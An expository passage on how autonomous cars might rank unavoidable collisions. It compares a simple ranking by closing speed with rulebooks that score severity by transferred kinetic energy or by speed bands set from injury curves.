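On a street where both cars brake to 30 km/h before they meet, the closing speed is 60 km/h and the ranking is right in every row. If they meet at 50 km/h each, the ranking is wrong whenever the car would hit the pedestrian at less than about 25 km/h. On a fast rural road, it is wrong much more often. A designer could use the simple ranking in towns with little loss.

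Rulebooks can do better because they can include a measure of how bad a violation is. Censi and colleagues suggest scoring an unavoidable collision by the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies, so that the car slows down as much as possible. That is a harm model, though a cruder one than an injury curve. A designer could also keep the three rules and divide each class into speed bands, with a slow brush against a pedestrian ranked as less severe than a fast head-on crash. The car would need only classes and speeds, and the public could still read the list. But someone would first have to use injury curves to decide where each band belongs.
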